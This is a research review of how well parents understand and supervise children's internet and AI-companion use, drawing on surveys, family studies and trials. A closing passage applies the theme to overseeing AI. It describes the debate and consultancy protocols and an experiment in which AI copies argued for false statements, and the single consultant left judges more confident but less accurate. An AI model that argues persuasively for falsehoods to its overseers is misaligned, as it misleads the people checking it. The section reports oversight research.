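These figures date from 2010, when a third of the children went online with a phone or other handheld device and many parents could still glance at a computer in passing. In the network's latest survey, 87 per cent of children used a smartphone to go online every day. Parents have probably not become better at noticing what happens online since 2010, but these figures can't show whether they have.

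Parents' confidence in what they know is a poor measure of what they actually know. The UK government's *Media Literacy Parents Study Management Summary* contrasts the 80 per cent of parents who feel confident that they know which platforms their child uses with the 24 per cent who feel *very* confident about what their child sees there. It infers that many parents believe they are better informed than they are. That may well be true, but the two figures use different thresholds. By the looser threshold, 73 per cent were also confident about what their child sees, and none of these figures shows how many parents were right.

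Parents could close much of the gap by asking, but many don't. About four in ten parents in Pew's survey had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. EU Kids Online (2026), which surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries, found that half had parents who talked to them about what they did online, down from 66 per cent in 2020. Parents were relying more on technical controls. Some of the fall may come from a change in which countries took part. France, Germany, Lithuania and Russia were included in 2020 but aren't in the list that Il Sole 24 Ore published for the new survey.

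In Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2025), 82 per cent of British children aged 8 to 17 said a parent had talked to them about using the internet safely, up from 78 per cent a year earlier. These talks don't necessarily mean that parents know what their children do online, because a safety talk mainly passes knowledge from parent to child.

### Who is better with the technology

In the 2010 European survey, 36 per cent of children said the statement "I know more about the internet than my parents" was very true of them. Another 31 per cent said it was a bit true, and 33 per cent said it was not true. So about a third of children claimed to know more than their parents, or about two-thirds if "a bit true" is counted.

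Parents in Britain were about as divided. Ofcom surveyed 2,071 children aged 5 to 15 and their parents, and its 2011 press release, *Half of parents say they know less about the internet*, reported that half of the parents said they knew less than their children. Ofcom got much the same result two years later, and even among parents of three- and four-year-olds, 14 per cent said their child knew more. A four-year-old may be quick with a tablet but can hardly know more about the internet than an adult in any broader sense, so some parents were probably judging how easily their child used a device. Most parents of the older children also said they knew enough to keep their child safe, which is consistent with knowing less than the child if safety depends more on judging harm than on operating an app.

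Marc Prensky, an American writer on education, named the popular version of this idea in 2001. He called people who grew up with computers and video games "digital natives", and older people "digital immigrants", who could learn the language but would always keep an accent. He was writing about pupils and teachers. Applied to families, the idea implies that children are skilled because of when they were born and that parents will never quite catch up.

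The surveys suggest that children's digital skills are uneven. In 2010, 56 per cent of 11- to 16-year-olds who answered said they could change the privacy settings on a social networking profile, and 51 per cent said they could block spam. *EU Kids Online 2020* (Smahel, Machackova and colleagues, 2020), which reports the next wave, found that most children aged 12 to 16 rated themselves highly at operating devices and dealing with people online. But their skill at finding information varied considerably between countries, and in most countries fewer than half said they could edit online content. The pattern was similar in the 2026 wave, in which children reported relatively strong technical and communication skills but weaker skills in evaluating information, understanding how algorithms shape what they see, and creating content.

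So a child can be good at one of these and bad at another. *Digital skills among children and youth*, which followed young people in six European countries through three rounds of questions, concluded that different skills develop along different paths. Knowledge also varies with family background. Sixty-three per cent of British 8- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom that they knew algorithms directed content to them. The figure was about three-quarters in families with professional or managerial jobs and about six in ten elsewhere, a difference that year of birth can't explain. Knowing that algorithms exist isn't technical knowledge either, since a girl may know that an algorithm picks her videos and have no idea why it keeps picking the same kind.

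Ofcom got mixed results when it tested children instead of asking them to rate themselves. It showed 8- to 17-year-olds who use search engines a screenshot of a Google search for trainers, and only 33 per cent recognised that the top results were there solely because somebody had paid. Teenagers did much better with an actress's Instagram post promoting a phone, which 73 per cent recognised as a paid endorsement. Ofcom's *Digital Natives lack online nous* (2015) had reported that most 12- to 15-year-olds didn't know video bloggers could be paid to endorse products. The questions and ages differ, but the contrast suggests that children learn to spot the kind of advertising they see most often.

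Teenagers' confidence is also an imperfect guide to their ability. In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 52 per cent of teenagers felt confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of those confident teenagers failed to pick out an AI-generated image in a short test. A parent who assumed that a confident teenager couldn't be fooled would often be wrong.

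People who know how to use a safety feature don't always use it. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of British 16- and 17-year-olds who said they knew how to block someone on social media rose from 81 to 89 per cent, and the share who said they knew how to report inappropriate content rose from 36 to 43 per cent. Ofcom found no matching rise in the share who had blocked someone or reported content.

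More skilled children aren't necessarily safer. Livingstone and colleagues thought it likely that children become more skilled as they use the internet more, but they also found that more children had encountered online risks in countries where more children went online daily. Some of the practice through which a girl learns to use an app also exposes her to more of its content. She can know how to block a stranger without recognizing that a friendly one should be blocked.

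None of this shows that parents would do better, because Ofcom gave these tests only to children. Parents did badly on the one fact it checked with them. Eighty-three per cent knew that most social media apps have a minimum age, but only a third correctly said that it was 13. Three in ten thought it was 14 or older, and 12 per cent thought it was 12 or younger. A father who hasn't used an app and doesn't know its age limit may still judge its harms well, but surveys like these don't test that.

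### Which uses parents can see

People also describe children's use of AI without researchers asking them. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared what parents and teenagers wrote on Reddit's public forums about young people's use of AI companions. These include apps built for social or romantic conversation, such as Character.AI, and general chatbots used in the same way.

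The researchers started with 3.2 million posts, published between January 2023 and July 2026 in two forums for teenagers and six for parents. They removed duplicates and fragments, searched for the names of AI products and general terms such as "chatbot", and had a language model select the relevant posts. That left 1,628 posts, 1,489 from the teenagers' forums and only 139 from the parents'. The researchers drew up 20 labels for types of use, risks, benefits and parents' responses. A language model labelled the whole collection, and two people labelled 100 posts by hand as a check.

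Emotional support or personal advice came up in 31 per cent of teenagers' posts and 19 per cent of parents'. Romantic or sexual use came up in 25 per cent of teenagers' posts and 36 per cent of parents'. The two groups differed much more on benefits and risks. Emotional support appeared as a benefit in 27 per cent of teenagers' posts and 5 per cent of parents', while sexual or age-inappropriate content appeared as a risk in 6 per cent of teenagers' posts and 47 per cent of parents'. But the groups mentioned attachment and dependence about equally often, and teenagers raised that risk more than any other.

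Berkane and colleagues explain this pattern by what a parent can notice from outside the conversation. Some uses leave signs beyond the chat, such as a light under the door at 2 a.m. Others, such as sexual ones, are noticeable only if a parent reads the messages. A parent may not notice a girl telling a chatbot about a quarrel with her friend even after reading the log, because she needn't stay up late and the log looks like ordinary conversation.

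| What the post raised | Trace outside the chat | Stands out in the log | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment or dependence, as a risk | Often: long or late sessions | Less clearly | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content, as a risk | Seldom | Yes | 6% | 47% |
| Emotional support, as a benefit | Seldom | No | 27% | 5% |

Two other findings fit the explanation. Parents named a companion app in 24 per cent of their posts, against 49 per cent for teenagers, though both groups named general assistants such as ChatGPT about equally often. PolyBuzz was the only companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did, typically because they had just found it on a child's phone. Parents' responses also depended on what they could see. They described restricting use in 39 per cent of posts and checking on it in 37 per cent, including unsuccessful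 attempts, but joining in the conversation in only 3 per cent.

Even what parents can see depends partly on the child. One parent wrote that they knew their daughter was deleting her chats. In Ofcom's survey, 23 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds admitted having deleted their browsing history. Among 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile on a social or messaging app, more than half had several, and about one in eight (23 per cent of those with several) kept one just for parents or family to see. Automatic alerts wouldn't necessarily tell parents about everyday conversations. Most of the 24 parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted an alert when their child raised a sensitive topic, but a complaint about a friend wouldn't trigger one unless the system responded to ordinary unhappiness, and then it would send alerts constantly.

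Visibility may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. A quarter of teenagers' posts discussed romantic or sexual use, so teenagers knew about it, and most of them didn't call it a risk. That part of the difference concerns judgement of harm more than awareness. The same goes for emotional support, which parents mentioned in 19 per cent of posts and called a benefit in only 5 per cent, so some of them had seen it and weren't pleased. Pew found a similar reluctance, with only 18 per cent of parents saying they would accept their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

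The choice of forums also matters, because parents tend to post when they want help. A mother whose son chats harmlessly with an AI Batman has little reason to write about it. Many of the parents' posts also concerned younger children. The rules for selecting posts may have widened some differences, because any post that named a companion app counted as relevant, even if it only complained that the app was down. Teenagers named such apps more often, so their posts probably include more with no mention of risks or benefits.

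Only 139 posts came from parents, so the 5 per cent figure for emotional support represents just seven posts. If the posts were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 per cent, still well below 27. The contrast over sexual content is better measured, because the language model's labels matched the human coders' more closely there. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.85 for sexual content but only 0.57 for emotional support as a benefit.

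These percentages also don't measure how many teenagers use AI in each way, which a nationally representative survey can estimate much better. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew survey, found that 12 per cent of US teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 16 per cent for casual conversation, and more than half for schoolwork. The Reddit posts are more useful for suggesting what a parent is likely to miss, which a later survey could test with matched pairs of parents and teenagers.

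### How far people's own answers can be trusted

Matched answers measure parents' awareness well only if the child tells the truth. A third of British 8- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom that they had given a false age to get into an app, and Ofcom warned that others may not have admitted it. When a child hides something from both her father and the interviewer, the two answers agree, and he appears better informed than he is. Matched surveys therefore probably understate the gap for secret behaviour.

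Self-ratings of fluency have a different weakness, because some groups rate themselves more generously than others. The European research project ySKILLS, in *Realising children's rights in the digital age*, found that boys reported better information skills than girls, and girls reported better communication skills than boys, but both did equally well on practical tasks. Parents and children may also differ in confidence, so a mother's statement that her son knows more could reflect her modesty as much as his ability. A company director's rating of his own grasp of AI is equally weak evidence.

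Answers about how harmful something is can be hard to score, even when they are honest and accurate. Berkane and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which parents treated a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while experts on child development looked for patterns over time. Deciding whose judgement was better would require evidence about what later happened to the children. Adults also do not always notice more than teenagers. In the Reddit posts, teenagers worried about chatbots that promoted unrealistic bodies and about the lack of confidentiality when they used AI as a therapist, and parents raised neither concern.

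Researchers could measure the competence gap more directly by giving a father and his daughter the same phone and the same tasks. They could ask both to find out who can message her and what happens when she reaches her time limit, then show both a set of conversations and ask which ones call for an adult. The daughter would probably be quicker with the settings. But the father's authority as a parent depends largely on whether he is better at recognizing the dangerous conversation, and researchers can't learn that by asking either of them who knows more about the internet.

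## Family studies: whether parents' supervision changes what children do

Parents who miss much of what their children do online can still make rules, talk to them or switch on a filter. Researchers have mostly studied whether this helps by surveying families and checking whether children with more supervision get into less trouble. The differences are usually small, and they are hard to interpret because parents often step in after something has gone wrong.

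### Four kinds of supervision

*Parental mediation* is researchers' term for what parents do to manage a child's media use. Researchers studying television had divided it into talking about programmes, restricting them and watching together. Livingstone and Helsper (2008), in *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use*, looked for similar types in a British survey from early 2004. Interviewers questioned children at home, and parents filled in a questionnaire about 24 rules and practices. Parents of 12- to 17-year-olds used seven or eight of these on average. Livingstone and Helsper sorted the practices into four types using factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to occur together.

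| Type | What it includes | How common it was | Link with the number of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active co-use | Talking about the internet, staying nearby, watching the screen, and rules such as not giving out personal information | 64% talked, 46% watched the screen | 0.05 |
| Interaction restrictions | Bans on email, chat rooms, instant messaging, games and downloading | 43% banned email, 13% chat rooms | −0.12 |
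| Technical restrictions | Software that filters or blocks | 33% had a filter | 0.02 |
| Monitoring | Checking afterwards which sites the child visited or what emails they had | 30% checked sites, 17% emails | 0.02 |

The last column covers risks that teenagers reported, such as landing on a pornographic site, giving out personal information or meeting an online contact in person. The figure of −0.12 means that teenagers whose parents scored one standard deviation higher on interaction restrictions reported 0.12 standard deviations fewer risks, after allowing for other characteristics of the child and parent. The other three figures were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

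Only bans on contact and downloading were associated with fewer risks, but a teenager who can't use a chat room can't meet her friends there either. The teenagers' age, sex, skills and frequency of use explained 28 per cent of the variation in risk. Adding their parents' characteristics and supervision raised that figure by at most one percentage point.

Later researchers have classified mediation differently. *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?* cites a review of ten questionnaires that found no consistent support for any one set of types. Two studies of "restriction" may therefore have measured different rules.

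### Whether skilled parents supervise differently

In the 2004 survey, parents who used the internet more, or rated themselves as more skilled, supervised in more ways. Livingstone and Helsper suggested that experience gives parents the knowledge or confidence to step in. But the children of skilled parents didn't report fewer risks. Children whose parents went online less often reported slightly more contact risks, such as receiving hurtful comments, though this was one weak result among many tested. The children's own skill mattered much more, and more skilled teenagers reported more risks.

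Skill also seems to affect which method parents choose. In *Maximizing opportunities and minimizing risks for children online*, Livingstone, Ólafsson and colleagues (2017) studied parents of 6- to 14-year-olds in eight European countries. Restriction was more common when the parent or the child had weaker digital skills, and it was associated with fewer risks but also fewer opportunities. This makes sense, because a parent who doesn't know which settings would make a chat app safer can still forbid it, a proxy rule that requires almost no fluency.

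The same researchers grouped parental controls and monitoring with conversation as "enabling mediation". According to LSE's *Digital skills matter in the quest for the holy grail* (2017), which summarises the work, these tools are better understood as a safe framework for the child's activities than as restrictions. On this view, a filter may let parents allow activities they would otherwise refuse.

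*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Predicting Parental Mediation of Children's Media Use* (Wang, Lwin and colleagues, 2023) combined 32 studies and found that parents with a more negative view of media restricted their children's use more, while parents who were more involved with their children talked with them more about it. Both correlations were about 0.16, stronger than those for demographic characteristics. A course that taught parents to use the settings might therefore change their supervision less than its organisers hoped if those parents already had a very negative view of apps.

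### Talking compared with restricting

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The studies here report their results as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. If half of all parents restrict their children and half of all children have some problem, an *r* of −0.06 would mean that 47 per cent of the restricted children have the problem, compared with 53 per cent of the others.

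*Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) combines 57 studies of media in general. *The associations of adolescent problematic internet use with parenting* (Lukavská, Hrabec and colleagues, 2022) covers only problematic internet use, in which young people can't stop themselves from going online despite the bad consequences.

| What parents do | Outcome | Correlation | Source |
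|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour combined | −0.06 | Collier and colleagues |
| Talk | Aggression | −0.08 | Collier and colleagues |
| Talk | Substance use | −0.11 | Collier and colleagues |
| Talk | Sexual behaviour | −0.06 | Collier and colleagues |
| Watch together | All four outcomes combined | 0.09 | Collier and colleagues |
| Restrict | Problematic internet use | 0.01 (not significant) | Lukavská and colleagues |
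| Talk | Problematic internet use | −0.02 (not significant) | Lukavská and colleagues |
| Show warmth in general | Problematic internet use | −0.17 | Lukavská and colleagues |

Neither talking nor restricting is clearly linked to better outcomes than the other. Talking was weakly linked to less aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour, but its overall link with the four outcomes wasn't significant. Talking and restricting both had correlations close to zero with problematic internet use. Lukavská and colleagues found that restriction was linked to more problematic use among older adolescents.

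Some individual analyses find more benefit in talking to children. *How can parents support children's internet safety?*, which uses the EU Kids Online data, found that children met fewer risks and came to less harm when their parents talked to them about the internet, stayed nearby and joined in. These children also did more online and had more skills, so the lower risk didn't come from keeping them offline. The British survey had found no such benefit from active co-use, and the two studies measured it with different questions.

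Parents' general warmth was more strongly linked to problematic internet use than anything they did about the internet in particular. *The association between parent-child relationship and problematic internet use* (Zhu, Deng and Wan, 2022) combined 75 studies with 110,601 participants and found a similar correlation, −0.18, for the quality of the relationship. In the example with half of the children in trouble, that would mean 41 per cent of those with good relationships were in trouble, compared with 59 per cent of the rest. A parent needs no technical knowledge to be warm. However, a teenager who won't put the phone down at dinner can also make a household less warm, so the correlation doesn't show how much a warmer parent could change.

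### How parents come to know

For decades, delinquency researchers found that well-monitored teenagers got into less trouble, and they advised parents to keep closer track of their children. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, noticed that the questionnaires in these studies typically measured how much parents knew about where their children were and what they were doing. Researchers took a high score as proof of monitoring, although parents may know these things because their children told them.

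Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 children aged 14 in central Sweden and their parents. They measured parents' knowledge separately from three possible sources of it: disclosure, in which the child volunteers information; solicitation, in which parents ask the child or the child's friends; and control, in which parents set rules about what the child may do. Parents' knowledge came mainly from disclosure. *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001), a Swedish account of the same research, adds that disclosure was also the source most closely linked to less rule-breaking and less contact with the police.

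In a review eleven years later, Racz and McMahon (2011) agreed that the questionnaires in earlier studies had largely measured what parents knew, not what they did to find out. Kapetanovic (2018) lists several later studies in which children's disclosure again seemed to be the most important source of parents' knowledge.

Parents' efforts may still be useful. Kiesner, Dishion and Poulin (2009) describe a study whose results suggested that monitoring might work indirectly. For example, if a father asks about the evening, his daughter may get used to telling him things, and he ends up knowing more. That study didn't take measurements over time, so it couldn't show whether asking came before telling.

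Disclosure has the same problem. A girl who has been shoplifting has more reason to hide things from her father than a girl who has done nothing wrong. Some of the link between openness and good behaviour must come from this. The Swedish survey compared different teenagers, so it couldn't show how much.

Still, the finding about where parents' knowledge comes from matters for a parent who can't operate the app. What he knows may depend less on his skill with the app than on whether his daughter is willing to talk to him. If he confiscates the phone whenever she admits that something went wrong, he is penalizing her for telling the truth, whereas Lupia and McCubbins recommended penalizing lies. The Swedish study didn't cover TikTok, though, and a child may be more willing to say where she went on Friday night than what she watched in bed.

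### When the trouble comes first

According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Bortom föräldraskap*, when Kerr and Stattin began a later project, virtually every study of parenting and adolescent problem behaviour assumed that parents affected children and not the reverse. If parents also react to their children, a useful rule can look useless or even harmful.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 girls are in trouble online. Parents restrict 15 of these 20, and also 20 of the 80 girls who are fine. The restrictions end the trouble for 5 girls and change nothing for anyone else. A researcher who then surveys the families will find trouble among 10 of the 35 restricted girls (29 per cent) and 5 of the 65 unrestricted girls (8 per cent). Restriction will look harmful, even though it helped 5 girls. If the restrictions had ended the trouble for 12 of the 15, the researcher would find trouble among 9 per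 cent of restricted girls and 8 per cent of unrestricted girls, and would probably report that restriction makes no difference.

In the 2004 British survey, teenagers were slightly more likely to have given out personal information online if their parents reported banning it (a correlation of 0.11). Livingstone and Helsper suggested that some parents had made the rule after finding out. Teenagers who themselves reported a ban were less likely to have given out information (−0.18). They concluded that a rule matters more if the child recognises it. That is plausible, but a teenager who has broken a rule may also prefer to tell an interviewer that there wasn't one.

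Similarly, *Associations between parental mediation and adolescents' internet addiction* found higher levels of addiction among adolescents whose parents monitored them more, and lower levels among those whose parents talked to them more. Monitoring may make addiction worse and conversation may reduce it, but the addiction could also affect how parents behave. Parents are more likely to check a child's phone when they are worried about the child, and find it easier to chat with a child who isn't always on the phone.

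Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same families over time. In *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices*, Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,928 Dutch adolescents in 2016 and again in the next two years. They counted nine symptoms of problematic social media use, such as being unable to think of anything else. They distinguished rules parents set in advance, such as no phone in the bedroom at night, from reactive restrictions, such as telling a child to switch it off now.

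In the first year's answers, adolescents with more rules had fewer symptoms, and those whose parents stepped in more often had more symptoms. *Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, a systematic review, found the same pattern across studies. These associations alone do not show that rules protect children or that stepping in makes them worse.

In the later surveys, by contrast, when an adolescent's symptoms rose, parents set fewer rules a year later (a standardised effect of about −0.25) and stepped in more often (about 0.25). Changes in either parental behaviour didn't predict later changes in symptoms. Geurts and colleagues suggested that parents may give up on rules that don't seem to work and tell the child to stop instead.

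The statistical model compares each family's supervision with its own usual level, so a permanent difference between families, such as strictness, can't explain the result. A change during the study, such as growing conflict at home, still could. The comparison was also less complete for symptoms, because the model detected no stable differences between adolescents and so measured everyone's symptoms against the sample average.

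The study also does not show that stepping in is useless. The estimated effect of stepping in on later symptoms was −0.04, with a margin of error from about −0.14 to 0.06. That range includes effects that Geurts and colleagues count as large (0.12). Only 37 per cent of the adolescents were still taking part in the third survey. A year is also a long gap, and a rule that helped for only a month would have little measurable effect a year later.

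Researchers can go further by starting before children have problems that parents might react to. Geurts (2025), in *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media Use*, selected 315 Dutch adolescents who had at most one symptom at the start and recorded who developed more in three later surveys. Strict rules made no clear difference overall, but they were associated with a lower risk for children younger than about 12 and a higher risk for those older than about 15 years and 8 months.

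That would explain why studies that mix ages find no link. But the two age-specific results were barely statistically significant, and the surveys took place during the pandemic, when families were at home more and schools moved online. A strict parent of a 16-year-old may also have been reacting to something other than symptoms, such as falling grades. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning the rules, software or training to families at random.

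### How many homes must filter

Filters are a useful test of supervision that requires little effort from parents, since a broadband company can switch one on by default. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash adapted a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. They estimated how many households must use a filter to prevent one young person from seeing sexual material. They calculated this by dividing 1 by the difference in exposure rates between homes without filters and homes with them.

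The paper's first analysis used 13,176 pairs of parents and 11- to 16-year-olds from the 2010 EU Kids Online survey. The last column of the table adds a comparison that isn't in the paper, the number of households that would be needed if filters blocked everything.

| Seen in the past year | Homes without a filter | Homes with a filter | Households per exposure prevented | The same for a perfect filter |
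|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 6 |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 8 |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 8 |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 27 |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 4 |

Przybylski and Nash would call filters practically useful only if the figure was below 10, and none of these figures is. That standard is harsh for rare material, since even a perfect filter would fail it for violent sex because so few children saw any. The same data could also support a more favourable summary, that children in homes with filters were 29 per cent less likely to have seen sexual material.

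But age probably explains part of that benefit, so the comparison makes supervision look more effective than it is. About 29 per cent of parents of 11-year-olds used a filter, compared with 15 per cent of parents of 16-year-olds, while exposure rose from 7.5 to 35.4 per cent between those ages. If filters did nothing and each age group were the same size, these differences would still produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, nearly half the gap in the table.

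Przybylski and Nash then surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their caregivers, after publicly registering how they would analyse the answers. This time 39 per cent of the teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months, both in homes with filters and in homes without. Teenagers in homes with filters were about twice as likely to have seen violent pornography (14 per cent compared with 7). Some parents may have turned the filter on because of what they had found, though the survey can't show this.

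The paper calls filters "entirely ineffective", which is stronger than its figures allow. The British sample makes it unlikely that filters prevent one exposure for every ten homes, but one for every 17 is within its margin of error. In both surveys, filters did little for the average teenager, who can use a friend's phone. Both surveys also relied on parents to know whether a filter was running. In the 2004 British survey, a fifth of parents weren't sure. An earlier study by Przybylski and Nash also found that filters didn't seem to protect teenagers from unpleasant experiences online, and 24 per cent of parents in that study were unaware of the technology (Medical Xpress, 2017). Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials and for researchers to check the filters themselves.

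### Project MYST

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also studied whether parents' supervision helps. With the University of Chicago, it surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year, in a project called Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends (MYST). The study is unpublished, and the public knows of it through testimony and documents in court cases against Meta.

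According to The American Bazaar, the study found that parents and home life had little to do with how attentive teenagers said they were to their own social media use, whether the parents or the teenagers described the supervision. Teenagers who had been through stressful events were more likely to have trouble moderating their use. Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reports that one in three teenagers and one in ten parents described compulsive use of Meta's platforms.

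The two sides in court read the findings differently. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist and paid expert witness for the state of New Mexico, said that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying to get them off. She took this as evidence that parents weren't to blame. Meta's lawyers argued that the survey asked whether teenagers felt they were using social media too much, not whether they were addicted.

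If Lembke described the data correctly, MYST has the same problem as the other surveys. Some parents may step in because their daughter is always on Instagram, which would hide any good their supervision did. The sample is also small. If supervision had a true correlation of −0.06 with some problem, the size Collier and colleagues found for restriction, a survey of 1,000 families would miss it about half the time. Without a published report, outsiders can't check the questions or the margins of error.

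Attentiveness and harm are also separate outcomes. A teenager can be well aware of how long she spends on an app and still see videos that encourage her to starve herself. Her father's rules may stop a stranger from sending her messages even if they don't make her more attentive to her scrolling.

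## Experiments: training the overseer, and letting experts argue before a judge

Experiments can avoid some of the problems of family surveys, and researchers have used them to test two remedies for an overseer who knows too little. One is to teach the overseer, and the other is to change how experts present what they know. The trials of teaching parents are mostly small or disappointing. The trials of changing how experts argue are more encouraging for human judges, but they come from research on supervising AI and did not study parents.

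### Teaching parents

*Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues, 2025) found only 11 studies of programmes that teach parents to keep children safe online. In five randomised trials, children's screen time fell by about half a standard deviation more when their parents had taken part. The margin of error runs from 0.08 to 0.85 standard deviations, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Most of the studies measured bullying or screen time, and screen time is only a proxy for harm.

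Two large trials tested cheap kinds of help, and neither found a benefit. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that families draw up a media use plan. Moreno, Binger and colleagues enrolled 1,520 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 12 to 17, and had one group complete the plan. About two months later, adolescents in both groups rated the extent to which each rule in the plan existed or was followed at home. The groups' scores differed by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about one point.

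Krossbakken, Torsheim and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,864 guardians of children aged 8 to 12 in Norway and mailed half of them a guide to regulating video games (*The effectiveness of a parental guide for prevention of problematic video gaming*, 2018). Four months later, the two groups didn't differ on gaming problems, sleep or parents' rules, although only 1,657 guardians answered the survey. Those who said they had read and followed the guide reported more gaming problems than those who hadn't, probably because parents were more likely to read it if their child already had a problem.

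Parents reported better results from longer courses. *Development and Validation of a Parent-Based Program for Preventing Gaming Disorder* (Li, Chau and Cheng, 2019) compared four-hour courses on gaming and on study skills among 362 parents in Hong Kong. The gaming course showed parents how to track playing time, look up a game's content without playing it, and work out why their child played. The table gives the average number of minutes per week that parents said their children played.

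| Parents' course | Before | One week after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 477 | 316 | 272 |
| Study skills | 343 | 228 | 254 |

Both groups reported that gaming time fell by a third within a week, though one group had learned nothing about games. Li and colleagues suggest that answering questions about gaming had made parents pay more attention to it. After that, gaming time kept falling in the group that took the gaming course and rose slightly in the other, which counts in favour of the course. But the groups weren't comparable to begin with. The researchers randomly assigned 70 schools to the two courses, and 39 agreed to take part after being told which course they would get. Parents who volunteered for the gaming course had children who played more, and unusually heavy playing may decline without any help. Symptoms of gaming disorder fell by similar amounts in both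 groups.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Structured Parent Training Program on Parents’ Active Mediation*, randomly assigned 62 Chinese parents to a twelve-hour course over six weeks or to no course. All had a child aged 12 to 15 with problematic smartphone use. The course mainly taught parents to listen, to voice worries without blame and to settle conflicts together. Two months after it ended, the trained parents still reported talking with their children about smartphones more than the others. The only evidence for this was the parents' own answers to four questions, and the course may have influenced those answers by teaching that good parents have such talks. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the children's phone use changed.

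Parents can also gain confidence without any training. In a non-randomised study, *Effects of a Media Prevention Program on Media-Related Knowledge and Awareness*, Poulain, Kiess and colleagues (2025) followed 41 parents whose children took a week-long media course at school in Leipzig, and 14 whose children hadn't taken it yet. Over three months, parents' confidence in guiding their children's media use rose by about as much in both groups. Without the second group, the rise would have looked like an effect of the course. Some of the newest research still lacks a comparison group, including *Effectiveness of the digital parental-family-centered program for problematic gaming and screen use* (Claesdotter-Knutsson, Wilts and colleagues, 2026), which followed 29 Swedish parents. *S-FAME*, a randomised trial of family support, has a planned sample of about 176 participants but no results yet.

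Even a successful programme may not work by making parents better overseers. *Therapeutic Interventions Targeted at Problematic Use of Digital Technology* describes a randomised trial in which children's screen time fell although parenting practices didn't change. None of the four trials described above reported whether parents understood the technology better afterwards. They can show whether a particular plan, guide or course worked, but not whether narrowing the competence gap makes parents supervise better. To find out, a researcher would have to test parents' fluency and awareness before and after a course, then check whether the children of those who learned most came to less harm.

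### One expert or two

AI developers expect to build systems that know more than any person who could check them, so they may face a competence gap that no training course can close. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

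In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In later ones, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped much less when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For example, participants had to say whether US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or merely supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners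 never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is false. About half of the participants in each experiment began with a mistaken general belief of this kind.

The participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The debate group then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. One copy defended the true statement and the other the false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and wrote its argument for a round before seeing the other's. In consultancy, a single copy defended either the true or the false statement, and the participant could question it. Everyone then chose again.

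| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one expert | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate; the majority of a group decided | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate; the group's votes counted according to confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's answers. Consultancy made people more confident without improving their answers, which ought to worry a regulator that hears mainly from the company it regulates.

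The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but it may overstate what debate can do. Judges gave 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Because they started below 50 per cent, their score would probably also have risen if they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin. People guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9 per cent of the time. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. The evidence for debate is therefore mostly the change in scores, a gain of 16 points with debate compared with a loss of 2.5 with consultancy, and the two groups had different starting scores.

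Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something they could apply to other questions. After a debate about 1970s policy, for instance, the researchers might ask whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 had been on a commercial flight or a test flight. People got 58.4 per cent of such questions right, which wasn't significantly above chance. It is still encouraging that they did nearly as well as when the final question matched the debate.

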